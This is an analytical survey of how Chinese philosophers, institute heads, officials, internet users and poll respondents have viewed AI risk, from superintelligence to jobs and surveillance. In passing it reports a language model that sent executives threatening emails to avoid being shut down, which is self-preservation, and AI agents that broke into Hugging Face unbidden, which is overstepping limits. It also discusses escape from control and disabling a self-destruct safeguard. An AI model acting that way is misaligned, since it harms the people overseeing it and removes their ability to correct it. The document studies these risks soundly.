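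Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took superintelligence more seriously than any of them. Jeff Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, summarised a long essay of Zhao's from 2018 for English readers. It divides the dangers into near and far ones. The near ones are dilemmas for self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Superintelligence is a threat to humanity's existence, and Zhao asked for three safeguards:

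- Energy must be practically unlimited, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligence do not compete for it.
- Every AI system should contain a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to change its own programming.
- The world needs a new kind of politics, which Zhao calls *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

A worldwide political order might resolve the objection Jiang conceded, that a country which stops will lose to one that doesn't, but it is a far bigger task than the other two. The bomb has a more basic problem, which is that a system clever enough to rewrite itself would have a reason to find the bomb and disable it first.

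Zhao says in the abstract of *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019) that the danger will come from AI's self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". A machine that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules. If it could also invent a language as powerful as a human one, it could do anything it wanted. Zhao adds that AI would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them.

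Despite Ding's title, this is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's argument, in which capacity and a badly chosen goal are enough to make a machine dangerous. Zhao's claim about hostility is partly true, since a machine that learned from human behaviour could learn greed and revenge as well as kindness. But harm does not require hostility, as Bostrom's gorilla example shows. Zhao's own point about the demand for unlimited energy also shows this, because two parties can fight over a scarce resource without hating each other. A machine that knew nothing of human values would also have no reason to spare what people care about.

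The philosopher Qin Zizhong, in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of AI and its limits"), mentions Hawking's warning, then discusses Zhao as someone who took the question further. Qin objects that Zhao defines human self-consciousness but doesn't explain how a machine would come to have it or how anyone could test for it. Qin would test for it by examining how a machine ranks its values and goals, and whether the rankings connect. But consistent ranking is weak evidence of a self, because any program that scores outcomes with a formula ranks them consistently.

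Qin also divides public anxiety about AI into the fear that it will make society very unequal while staying unconscious, and the fear that it will become self-conscious and may dominate or end humanity. This division leaves out Bostrom's case, in which an AI ends humanity without being conscious.

Some philosophers accepted the danger but expected people to keep pace with it. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) ("Humanism in the age of AI"), Han Shuifa of Peking University grants that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy humans. He argues that people improve their own intelligence as they improve their machines, and must now consciously direct their own evolution. Jiang, by contrast, had already argued against merging with machines. He told the Shanghai audience that if someone can implant memories, we may no longer know who we are, and humanity will still have been exterminated,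 only gently.

By September 2025, at least some of the discussion had moved on to remedies. Yang Qingfeng's *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) compares four scientific approaches, including "superalignment", the attempt to make even superintelligent systems do what people want.

### Three heads of AI institutes

Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen have more influence over research than the philosophers. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang, who helped found the field in China in 1978, heads Tsinghua University's AI institute. The newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects their views.

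Huang is the most certain that machines will overtake us. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain" by imitating the human brain, physically or in software. He thought such machines could run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He has consistently forecast human-level AI for around 2045. In 2024 he said that by then AI could do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster, and asked what would be left for us to do.

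Huang reasoned about self-improvement similarly to Hawking but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He expected the superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people and hoped that humanity would merge into its evolution, though he added that it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils".

Six years later, Huang helped write one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of human-level AI, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence", 2021). Liu Yuqing, Huang and colleagues trace the risk to three sources: people cannot interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and nobody could control an autonomous consciousness. They recommend limiting a system's basic values, selecting its motives and giving it human values. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also uses the term "motivation selection", so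 he probably influenced the paper.

The paper's recommendation to give AI human values contradicts Zhao Tingyang, who thought human values the most dangerous thing one could teach it. Neither side has solved the problem. Zhao does not show how a machine without human values would be safe, and the newsletter article finds the paper's proposals muddled. For example, the paper suggests evolving human values in a computer, then calls this extremely difficult and proposes copying a whole brain instead. It also uses "consciousness" both for a useful ability to learn and for the thing that escapes control.

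Zhang Bo worries about losing control of much simpler machines. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he told a conference in Wuzhen that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control," he said, while machines' intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could fully explain or reliably direct neural networks, the layered models behind deep learning. This is a weaker loss of control than the one Hawking described, because people could still switch the systems off, but it undermines the idea that control becomes a problem only once machines are very intelligent.

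Zhang also thinks that intelligence and obedience conflict in principle, because machines need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so people cannot control them completely. He has said that if their intelligence surpasses ours, "we will lose control over them", and he wants such machines restricted and regulated. Like Zhao, he connects catastrophe with "subjective consciousness". The newsletter article suggests that he means long-term goals, awareness of the situation and an ability to plan, which would bring him close to Bostrom. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in these concerns.

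Huang's remedies have been less consistent. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he still credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. In the same interview he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. BAAI itself has not produced much safety research.

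Zhou Bowen has concentrated more on keeping safety work level with progress than on when machines might surpass people. Under his "AI-45° law", development should follow the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. A system below the diagonal is more capable than it is safe. Zhou's speech on the idea came soon after the American evaluation group METR published a similar graph, which may have influenced him. The rule is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, so two laboratories could place the same system on opposite sides of the line.

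Zhou has backed his principle with more research than Huang has. His laboratory is one of China's most active in AI safety and has done much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He wants developers to "make safe AI" from the start rather than add safety afterwards. But the laboratory's main example of this approach, a model called SafeWork-R1, was trained much like other leading models, using worked examples of reasoning and rewards for answers that a computer can check.

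## How did the threat from AI become a question of social order?

Jiang Xiaoyuan expected AI to put people out of work and society to break down before any machine destroyed humanity. The Chinese government worried about unemployment and social disorder but wrote little about the destruction of humanity. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national plan for AI on 20 July 2017, three months after Hawking's Beijing speech and five days after Musk warned the American governors. The plan was finished on 8 July, so it was not a response to Musk's speech, and it mentions neither man.

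### The plan of July 2017

Most of the plan is about growth. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. In one paragraph on dangers, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists changes in employment, problems for law and social theory, violations of privacy and challenges to international norms. It predicts far-reaching effects on "the management of government, economic security, and social stability". The plan's answer is to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". As Sheehan pointed out, *anquan* ("safe") in this formula may refer to national security.

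The paragraph just before it presents AI as a way to keep order. AI can give early warning of major events and follow changes in "group cognition" and psychology, and so play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". Within a few lines, AI appears as both a threat to stability and a tool for protecting it.

Like Hawking in Beijing, the State Council separated near-term from long-term concerns. It focused on employment in the near term and "the impact on social ethics" in the long term, whereas Hawking's long-term concern was the loss of control over superintelligence.

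The plan's research goals include systems that combine humans and machines, whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The plan comes closest to Hawking's fear when it names "robot alienation" as an international problem to study, though it does not explain the term. In Marxist writing, alienation occurs when something people have made comes to hold power over them, so the term could cover a robot that escapes control. A two-word reference in such a long document does not amount to a policy, but this was an industrial plan, and its silence on extinction does not prove that no official had thought about it.

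Under the plan, the media were also to spread news of AI's achievements until its healthy development became "a consensus in all of society", and to guide public opinion.

### A lecture to the legislature

In autumn 2018, Tan Tieniu, a pattern recognition specialist and then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions. In the lecture, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), he described an "angel camp", which expects AI to bring a new industrial revolution, and a "devil camp", which considers it more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war.

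Tan repeated Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons without crediting him. Tan then cited a report by 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, on the malicious use of AI, which is about people who use AI to attack other people. Musk's fear of a machine that nobody controls was already missing from the discussion.

Later in the lecture, Tan returned to the threat, listing among the public's misconceptions the belief that robots will rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans. He said such mistakes harm the development of AI, and he asked for more popular science to end the public's "misunderstanding of and panic towards AI". He was right to object to a firm date, since nobody had good grounds for one. But he also told the legislators that all-round human-level intelligence was the field's "grand ultimate goal", and did not discuss what might happen once researchers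 had reached it.

The risks Tan did accept were social. He listed "loss of control over security" first, then law, morals, ethics and privacy. His examples were two legal puzzles, a motion in the European Parliament to treat advanced robots as "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia's decision to make a robot a citizen. He said these challenged "the current social order and public management system". He said little about unemployment. China's supply of workers was shrinking, and he hoped an "intelligence dividend" would make up for it.

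Tan used Western worries about AI to argue that other countries were ahead of China in regulation. He cited the founding of OpenAI, which he credited to Tesla and described as an effort to develop friendly AI.

### The Marxist argument

Tan had described the social effects of AI without a theory of where they came from. The Marxist scholar Yuan Wei offered one in 2021. He argued that people who fear AI's rule assume, without noticing it, that AI is a kind of person with greater abilities than ours. His reply goes as follows:

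1. Human beings differ from everything else because they practise (实践), which means that they change the world on purpose, creatively and knowing what they do. Marx wrote that the worst architect is better than the best bee because he builds the house in his head first.
2. AI does not practise. It carries out instructions, or learns within limits that an algorithm has set. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. AI doesn't even have an animal's need for food and drink.
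3. AI is therefore a product of human powers, a "machine 2.0", and cannot rule its makers.
4. Its benefits and risks come from how people use it. That depends on who owns it and what their society values, and both depend on the mode of production.
5. Under capitalism, owners use AI for profit. It will put people out of work, including some who work with their heads, and widen the gap between classes. Under socialism it will give everyone more free time.

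Yuan also blames capitalism for the risk of extinction that Hawking feared. He argues that capitalist countries have conflicting interests and fight wars, and that they might destroy humanity with intelligent weapons. Under socialism, he says, only small, controllable risks remain, such as crimes between individuals. He concludes that China has an unmatched institutional advantage and should seize the chance to develop AI.

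Yuan quoted Hawking's Beijing speech from the Chinese text, with its mistranslation of "full AI". In that version, the warning is about AI developing in every direction, and a reader could naturally ask what kind of society is developing it.

Much of the argument is reasonable, since ownership affects who loses a job and who gets the profits, and companies racing for profit may cut corners on safety. But it doesn't account for a system that acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. Bostrom's problem arises between a machine and whoever gives it a goal, so a public owner who wants the best for everyone can still describe that goal badly. The mistake can matter even if the machine is not a person and doesn't understand what it is doing. A capitalist company owned the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it had not told them to do so. A state laboratory could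 have the same accident, and rivalry between states could rush its work as much as competition rushes a company's.

Yuan's second step also holds up poorly now that AI has found new mathematical proofs. He wrote that AI cannot find a new way of doing something beyond what its algorithm specifies, let alone invent anything.

Li Mi (李谧, 2021), another Marxist scholar, agrees with Yuan in *人工智能的民生伦理审视* ("An ethical examination of AI and people's livelihood") that AI does harm under capitalism and good under Chinese socialism. But Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2023), of Fudan University's centre for the study of Marxism abroad, asks in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The coming of posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question") whether an AI with human-like consciousness but without human limits on memory and stamina might dethrone humanity and take its place.

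### Musk's warning to the Party

At the end of May 2023 Musk spent three days in China, where he visited Tesla's Shanghai factory and met high-ranking officials. He described his conversations with them on 12 July in a live audio discussion with two members of the US Congress. According to Butts (2023), in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, Musk said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the power of the Communist Party, an argument Yuan had left out. He thought the warning "resonated because no government wants to find itself unseated" in this way, and that Beijing was concerned about the risk and was taking action on regulation.

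Musk is the only known source for this exchange. Chowdhury's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* repeats his story from the same broadcast. Musk also had reasons to describe Beijing as receptive. He admitted to "some vested interests in China" (The Washington Times, 2023), and he was trying to persuade American politicians, who doubted that China would take part, to support international rules. He may well have given the warning, but his account of how the officials took it is a guess.

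The regulation he pointed to only weakly supports that guess. The day after the broadcast, China's internet regulator published its first rules on generative AI, which produces text and images. But earlier Chinese rules on algorithms had served largely to keep out politically sensitive content, and in 2023 chatbots criticising the Party were a much more immediate problem than AI that could overthrow it.

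Musk's argument is a good one, because a machine able to take control from humanity would also take it from governments, whatever their economic system. This gives leaders who care mostly about staying in power a reason to care about extinction. But it may not make them cautious, because a government that fears a disobedient superintelligence could try to build an obedient one before anyone else does, rather than support an international ban.

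### The doubters of 2025

By 2025 many prominent Chinese complaints about AI were about investment and hype, and had little to do with the survival of humanity or the Party. Fu (2025) collected them in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Tan Tieniu worried that provinces would all rush into AI and leave behind overcapacity and bad debts, and he had warned the legislators about the same herd behaviour in 2018. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, said that people exaggerated isolated successes and promised too much. The economist Wu Xiaoying saw heavy investment in AI but no matching rise in productivity across the economy.

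That July, Xi Jinping also asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. His question was about duplicated investment.

Other critics thought AI would do too much rather than too little. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that technological progress has no "trickle down effect" on employment. Huang Yiping of Peking University pointed to Samsung's almost unstaffed factories and feared that workers might no longer earn a stable income. Nie Huihua of Renmin University said that AI benefits business owners and not workers, which is what Yuan had expected of capitalism. Both complaints can be true, because a firm can replace its staff with software that is only slightly cheaper, so that the workers lose their income and the economy gains very little.

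Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, warned of "existential risks" from large language models and gave the example of one that sent company executives threatening emails to avoid being shut down. Fu reports this under "social risks", next to data leaks, deepfake scams and a warning from the Ministry of State Security that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion. The grouping is Fu's, not Yao's, but Tan's lecture also treated loss of control as one social problem among several.

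Fu's article shows that well-placed people in China could criticise the AI boom in public. It is a less reliable guide to how many did, because it collects quotations from sceptics. Fu calls doubt about language models the prevailing consensus among experts, but acknowledges in a note that the survey behind this claim dates from March 2023, before China had released its first AI chatbot.

### Slowing AI down to protect jobs

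The government took up the worry about jobs in earnest in 2026. On 27 January the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and employment (Xinhua, *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs*, 2026). In a later commentary on the news site Huanqiu, Qiu Chaoyi (邱超奕, 2026) told readers not to think of AI as "floods and savage beasts" (洪水猛兽), because steam engines and assembly lines had also taken some jobs but created many more. In 2017 Kai-Fu Lee had rejected this comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

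Others wanted the state to measure the danger first. At the legislature's 2026 session, the deputy Ma Yide proposed a system for assessing AI's effects on employment. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) explains that China's AI rules covered content, data and the ethics of algorithms, but provided no systematic early warning of job losses.

In June the State Council published a plan to put employment first from 2026 to 2030. Its opening lines connect jobs with the country's "lasting order and stability" (长治久安), and its bottom line is to avoid any risk of mass unemployment. Huang notes in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that the plan gives priority to keeping jobs in labour-intensive industries.

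The promised document came out on 23 October. It contains 18 tasks, most of them about new occupations, training and support for people who change jobs. The Chinese text also includes measures to slow AI down:

- Employers should use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous.
- In labour-intensive industries, officials are to manage the scope, intensity and pace of AI's use with caution, so that it affects as few workers as possible.
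- The government encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they tell workers in advance that AI will affect their jobs and help them move to new ones.
- Where a project needs official permission to enter a market and could cost many jobs, reviewers must assess the risk to employment at the same time.

By then AI had spread widely. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with a yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted it by the end of 2025, and that the core AI industry was worth 1.2 trillion yuan that year. If that figure covers the same companies as the 2017 plan's target for 2030, the industry had passed the target five years early.

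The government had thus accepted that it may be right to hold a technology back before it does damage. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Cai Fang made the general case for acting early at a conference that year, saying that AI's effect on employment was still highly uncertain and that institutions should be ready before people feel it. Hawking had reasoned in the same way about superintelligence, treating uncertainty as a reason to start research on control early.

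The October measures, however, would do little to prevent the loss of control that Hawking warned about. They slow the use of AI in some workplaces, while the same document calls for more AI companies and more investment in them. Assessors would ask how many people a system replaces, so a program that can break out of its test environment would pass if it replaced nobody. Much of the wording is also weak. Companies are only encouraged to give notice, and officials assess projects as circumstances allow, except in the fields that need permission. Officials wrote about loss of control in other documents during these years.

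Yuan's argument was still in use that autumn. Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Party's central school, attributed the "Engels' pause", a period in the Industrial Revolution when output grew but wages hardly did, to the relations of production around a technology rather than the technology itself. Yuan had promised that workers would not lose their jobs under socialism, but the State Council evidently thought that workers in China needed protection from job losses.

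*中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, objects to discussing all these dangers together. It argues that people who worry about lost jobs and about an AI that dominates humanity demand early and strict regulation of everything, as though all the risks would arrive at once. This is a fair point about drafting laws, but putting the risks in order of arrival, as the State Council did in 2017, makes it easy to put off preparing for the last one until it is too late.

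### Rulers who stay in control

Hawking warned in Cambridge that AI could help the few oppress the many, but his Beijing speech did not include this warning. Some Chinese academics have since written about the danger. The boldest is Tao Dongfeng, a liberal professor of literature, who sees AI as both a path to a new totalitarianism and a tool of it. In *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, Tao writes that a ruler who wants absolute loyalty will no longer have to indoctrinate or frighten anyone, because a tiny, invisible implant will secure that loyalty.

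Tao refers to "a certain ruler" and takes most of his examples from abroad, including Nazi Germany. Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a China scholar at Trier University who introduced the English edition, wonders how such an essay could stay online in China and suggests that the authorities may want to see how people react to it. She also calls Tao a master of the "edge ball", a table-tennis shot that just clips the table, which in Chinese also means going up to the limit of what censors allow.

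Musk had warned officials about an AI that disobeys its rulers, whereas Tao fears what rulers could do with an obedient one. Better methods of control would reduce the danger Musk described but could increase the one Tao describes, unless something also limits the people who give the orders. Calls for AI to stay under human control, including Hawking's and Beijing's, do not specify which humans should have that control.

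Software that looks for disloyalty already exists, unlike a chip that produces loyalty, but it may work less well than Tao assumes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, argues that a system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold leads the police to harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice. To take an invented example, suppose a city of a million people has 100 active plotters, and a program catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. The police get a list of 90 plotters and almost 10,000 innocent people, and cannot tell which is which. The article describes China as switching between tight and loose settings for this reason. More accurate AI would ease the dilemma, and the dilemma may matter little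 to rulers who don't mind harassing thousands of innocent people.

Other Chinese authors share part of Tao's diagnosis. Luo Biliang (罗必良, 2025), in *利维坦* ("Leviathan"), describes how the organisers of the Asian Games in Hangzhou combined the health codes, purchases and movements of three million spectators into digital profiles. The system could warn of crowding and steer people elsewhere with discount coupons. Luo thinks people need powerful systems to deal with danger but are right to fear them. Luo wants algorithms that the public can inspect.

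In *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social order in the age of AI"), Zheng Yongnian (郑永年, 2025) worries that people who misuse AI tools damage their own intelligence. A few companies have the technology, control is highly centralised, and users are scattered. Zheng compares the result to a flock of sheep with AI as the sheepdog, whereas Tao would see the shepherd as the danger. Zheng wants the government to take the central role and to do more internet monitoring and intelligence gathering.

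In 2026 a Chinese journal published a translation of an article that takes the Marxist argument in the opposite direction. In *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The obscure politics of AI"), Federico Cugurullo (2026), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, calls uncontrollable AI a myth. He argues that a few powerful groups control the technology through undemocratic decisions, and that citizens should be able to direct its development or stop it from the start. Yuan also traced the danger to whoever owns AI, but concluded that China should build more of it. Cugurullo's demand for a public say would be as unwelcome in Beijing as in California. But public control would not settle Hawking's question, because citizens can misjudge what a machine will do just as a company or a ministry can.

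## What have Chinese internet users and survey respondents said?

Cugurullo wanted citizens to decide how AI should develop. Researchers have studied Chinese citizens' views of AI through their posts on WeChat, Zhihu and Weibo, and through polls. Chinese poll respondents are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. But few pollsters have asked them about the danger that Hawking and Musk described, and the answers depend a lot on how the question is worded.

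### 140,000 articles

In the largest comparison, communication researchers in Zurich and Mannheim collected 140,000 articles about AI from WeChat public accounts and People's Daily Online. The articles were published between 2015 and 2018, a period that includes AlphaGo's victory and Hawking's Beijing speech. The researchers expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view.

To sort so many articles, they used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They then assigned the topics to frames, such as a social and ethical frame. They measured each article's tone by dividing its number of positive words by its number of negative words.

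Coverage of AI on WeChat was surprisingly similar to that on People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's newspaper. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both, most articles dealt with AI's economic potential, the tone was strongly positive, and there was little critical debate. None of the common topics identified on People's Daily Online belonged in the social and ethical frame.

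This is good evidence of the general tone of what Chinese readers saw, but weak evidence of what they read about extinction. A topic model picks out what many articles have in common, so it could miss a few hundred articles on the end of humanity among 140,000. Companies also run public accounts to promote themselves, and have no reason to discuss human extinction there. Word counts can mislead too, since an article may use positive words such as "powerful" and "intelligent" to describe the machine Hawking feared.

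### Concerns for humanity

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, read a much smaller sample themselves. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to the end of 2020. On WeChat they found 1,173 posts and kept 395, after removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports. From Zhihu they took 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts. For every post they noted up to three hopes or concerns. These are the shares they report for eight kinds of concern:

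| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can understand | 5.6% | 2.3% |

The row for humanity covers more than fear of extinction. It includes posts about machines that surpass people and threaten the human race, but also posts about AI isolating people from each other, replacing their senses and body parts, or taking compassion out of nursing and teaching. Many Zhihu users who worried about human autonomy were thinking of a strong, self-conscious AI that would manipulate people. That is close to Hawking's fear, but it is counted in another row. The share of posts about loss of control could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

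Fears of a takeover were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018, and users often illustrated them with science fiction such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. The WeChat authors, almost half of whom were researchers in AI ethics and governance, frequently cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Mao and Shi-Kupfer give no figures by year, so their article doesn't show how far the fears declined after 2018.

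The two researchers conclude that Zhihu users gave special weight to the future of humanity. Their figures do not really support this, because that concern had a slightly smaller share on Zhihu than on WeChat, and a smaller share than employment. The eight rows also add up to 91% on WeChat but only 54% on Zhihu, which leaves almost half of Zhihu's concerns unaccounted for. The researchers first compared their judgements on 20 items from each site, but each then coded only one site, so some of the difference between the sites may come from how the two of them coded.

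On WeChat, 27% of the posts stressed risks and only 7% took a generally positive view. On Zhihu, the figures were 39% and 19%. The search terms explain much of the apparent contradiction with the study of 140,000 articles, since people who write about the ethics of AI usually think that something about it needs discussing. Mao and Shi-Kupfer say that the public's anxiety contradicts the widespread belief that Chinese people are positive about digital technology. Their sample shows that some people are anxious and can publish their worries, but not how common such anxiety is.

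In 2014 one Zhihu user wrote that he was not afraid of AI, because to last 100,000 years a civilisation will probably have to move from carbon to silicon. He accepted most of Hawking's forecast and welcomed it, as Huang Tiejun did when he hoped humanity would merge with the superbrain. Another user expected capitalists to keep AI from becoming too good, because people without jobs cannot buy anything. The same user thought that if everyone owned the machines, people would work only when they wanted to. Others saw both benefits and risks and trusted people to control how AI develops, often because they distinguished weak AI from strong AI.

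### Satire and outrage on Weibo

Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of AI-generated work. A campaign about cheating with AI drew 2.3 billion views, and Zhang thinks it contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024.

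Zhang also found that posts with "existential or justice-oriented concerns" got up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts that followed official policy. This is only weak evidence of a large audience for warnings like Hawking's, because the category combines existential worries with complaints about unfairness, and the complaints may have attracted most of the attention. The difference could also reflect who was posting. Gold V accounts, which belong to popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post, 7.3 times the average of 16.09 for Blue V accounts, which belong to organisations. If both results come from the same comparison, they may only show that Weibo users prefer popular individuals to organisations.

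All three studies, like Duff's study of Western essays, miss whatever censors or platforms had deleted before the researchers collected their data. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, for example. Because warnings about superintelligence rarely criticise anyone in China, deletion probably distorts the figures for surveillance or accidents more than those for extinction. Mao and Shi-Kupfer add that they depended on how the search engines Sogou and Baidu choose their results, and that the authorities pay people to post some of what looks like public opinion on Chinese social media.

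### A poll at two elite universities

Pollsters can ask everyone the same question, including people who never write about AI. For the most useful Chinese poll on extinction, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited the students through Treehole, online forums open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

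Many of the survey's questions came from American polls, especially an April 2023 online poll of 2,444 US adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The American figures below come from that poll, except the figure on a threat to humanity, which comes from the polling company YouGov.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
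| Government should regulate AI | 85% agree | 70% in favour |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% at least moderately likely |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 49% little or none | 72% little or none |
| AI's place among causes of extinction | Last | Last |

The students' answers to two questions seem to conflict. When Corvino and Li asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When asked which AI risks concerned them most, they ranked existential risk third overall, after surveillance and misinformation, though it came second when only first choices are counted.

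But the two questions compare different things, so a student can think that nuclear war is much more likely than AI to end humanity and still regard extinction as one of the worst things AI could do. The first question also asks about likelihood, whereas concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Existential risk did better on first choices than overall, which suggests that it divided the students, with some putting it at the top and others near the bottom.

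Existential risk's third place does not necessarily mean that respondents were very worried about it, since something has to rank third even if nobody is very worried about anything on the list. It might also have ranked lower if the list had included a separate entry for unemployment, which is a leading Chinese concern in other surveys.

Twice as many students supported a pause in AI development as agreed that AI could threaten the human race, so at least 17% of the students wanted a pause without sharing Hawking's fear. They may have been thinking of surveillance, misinformation or politics. Support for slowing AI down is therefore a poor measure of how many people expect a catastrophe.

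By the same arithmetic, at least 32% of students expected AI to become more intelligent than people but did not agree that it could threaten humanity. Most of the Boao panel had taken this position in 2016. Kai-Fu Lee's argument that such machines may never come can't explain why these students were calm, because they expected the machines to come. They may have thought that people would keep control, or that a more intelligent machine would have no reason to harm anyone, but the poll had no question about their reasons.

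### How different are the Americans?

Support for a pause was much higher in the American poll (51%) than in the Chinese one (35%), and YouGov found even more American support, between 58% and 61%. But the American polls covered adults of all ages and education levels, while Corvino and Li surveyed young people at China's two best universities, so part of the gap is between elite students and the general public. The American polls also took place soon after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the Chinese poll a year later, when fewer people were talking about it.

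In another Chinese poll, by Zeng Yi's research centre in Beijing, 27% of respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported pausing all research on large models. If these were separate groups, about a third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, close to the share among the students. When the centre asked whether every large model used in social services must follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, 91% said yes.

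The gap on extinction, 17% against 44%, matters most here but is also the least reliable, because the surveys asked different questions. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. A student who thought a threat possible but was not worried could have answered either way. Wording also made a difference in the United States, where fewer people thought extinction likely when Rethink Priorities asked about it within 10 or 50 years than in YouGov's poll.

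Two rows of the table don't fit the usual contrast between fearful Americans and confident Chinese. Americans also put AI last among the causes of extinction, and the Chinese students were more worried about AI in daily life, although Corvino and Li describe the two results as a similar trend. Even if every neutral or uncertain Chinese student is counted as unworried, the unworried share rises only to 69%, below the American 72%.

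The finding that 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI is hard to interpret. The survey included no comparison questions about regulating cars, cosmetics or video games, for which support might have been just as high. "Regulate" could mean anything from preventing a runaway machine to removing forbidden posts. "Yes" was also the politically safe answer, as Corvino and Li point out, though support for regulation is high in the United States as well.

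The students answered anonymously but had to give a WeChat ID to be paid, so they had some reason to be careful. Yet they ranked "surveillance or loss of privacy", a sensitive subject in China, as the top risk, so caution did not stop all of them from naming it. Corvino and Li conclude that the students see surveillance and the loss of freedom as a serious risk. That goes slightly too far, because the wording of the option left open who was watching. Some students may have meant the large internet companies, as Kai-Fu Lee did when he asked Hawking about privacy.

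### More hope or less fear?

International surveys cover a wider public but include fewer questions about the danger. The largest is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which compares 47 countries. In China, 69% of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the second-highest share after Nigeria, compared with 35% in the United States. More than 80% of the Chinese respondents felt optimistic and excited about AI, and 43% felt worried, one of the lowest shares among the countries surveyed.

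The University of Melbourne and KPMG's separate summary for China, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that only 10% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or observed some, most often inaccurate results.

The survey has two measures of Chinese worry about AI: 43%, from a question about a feeling, and 67%, from questions about particular outcomes. Both figures include people who reported only moderate worry. A journalist could use the survey to report either that most Chinese people are worried about AI or that most are not.

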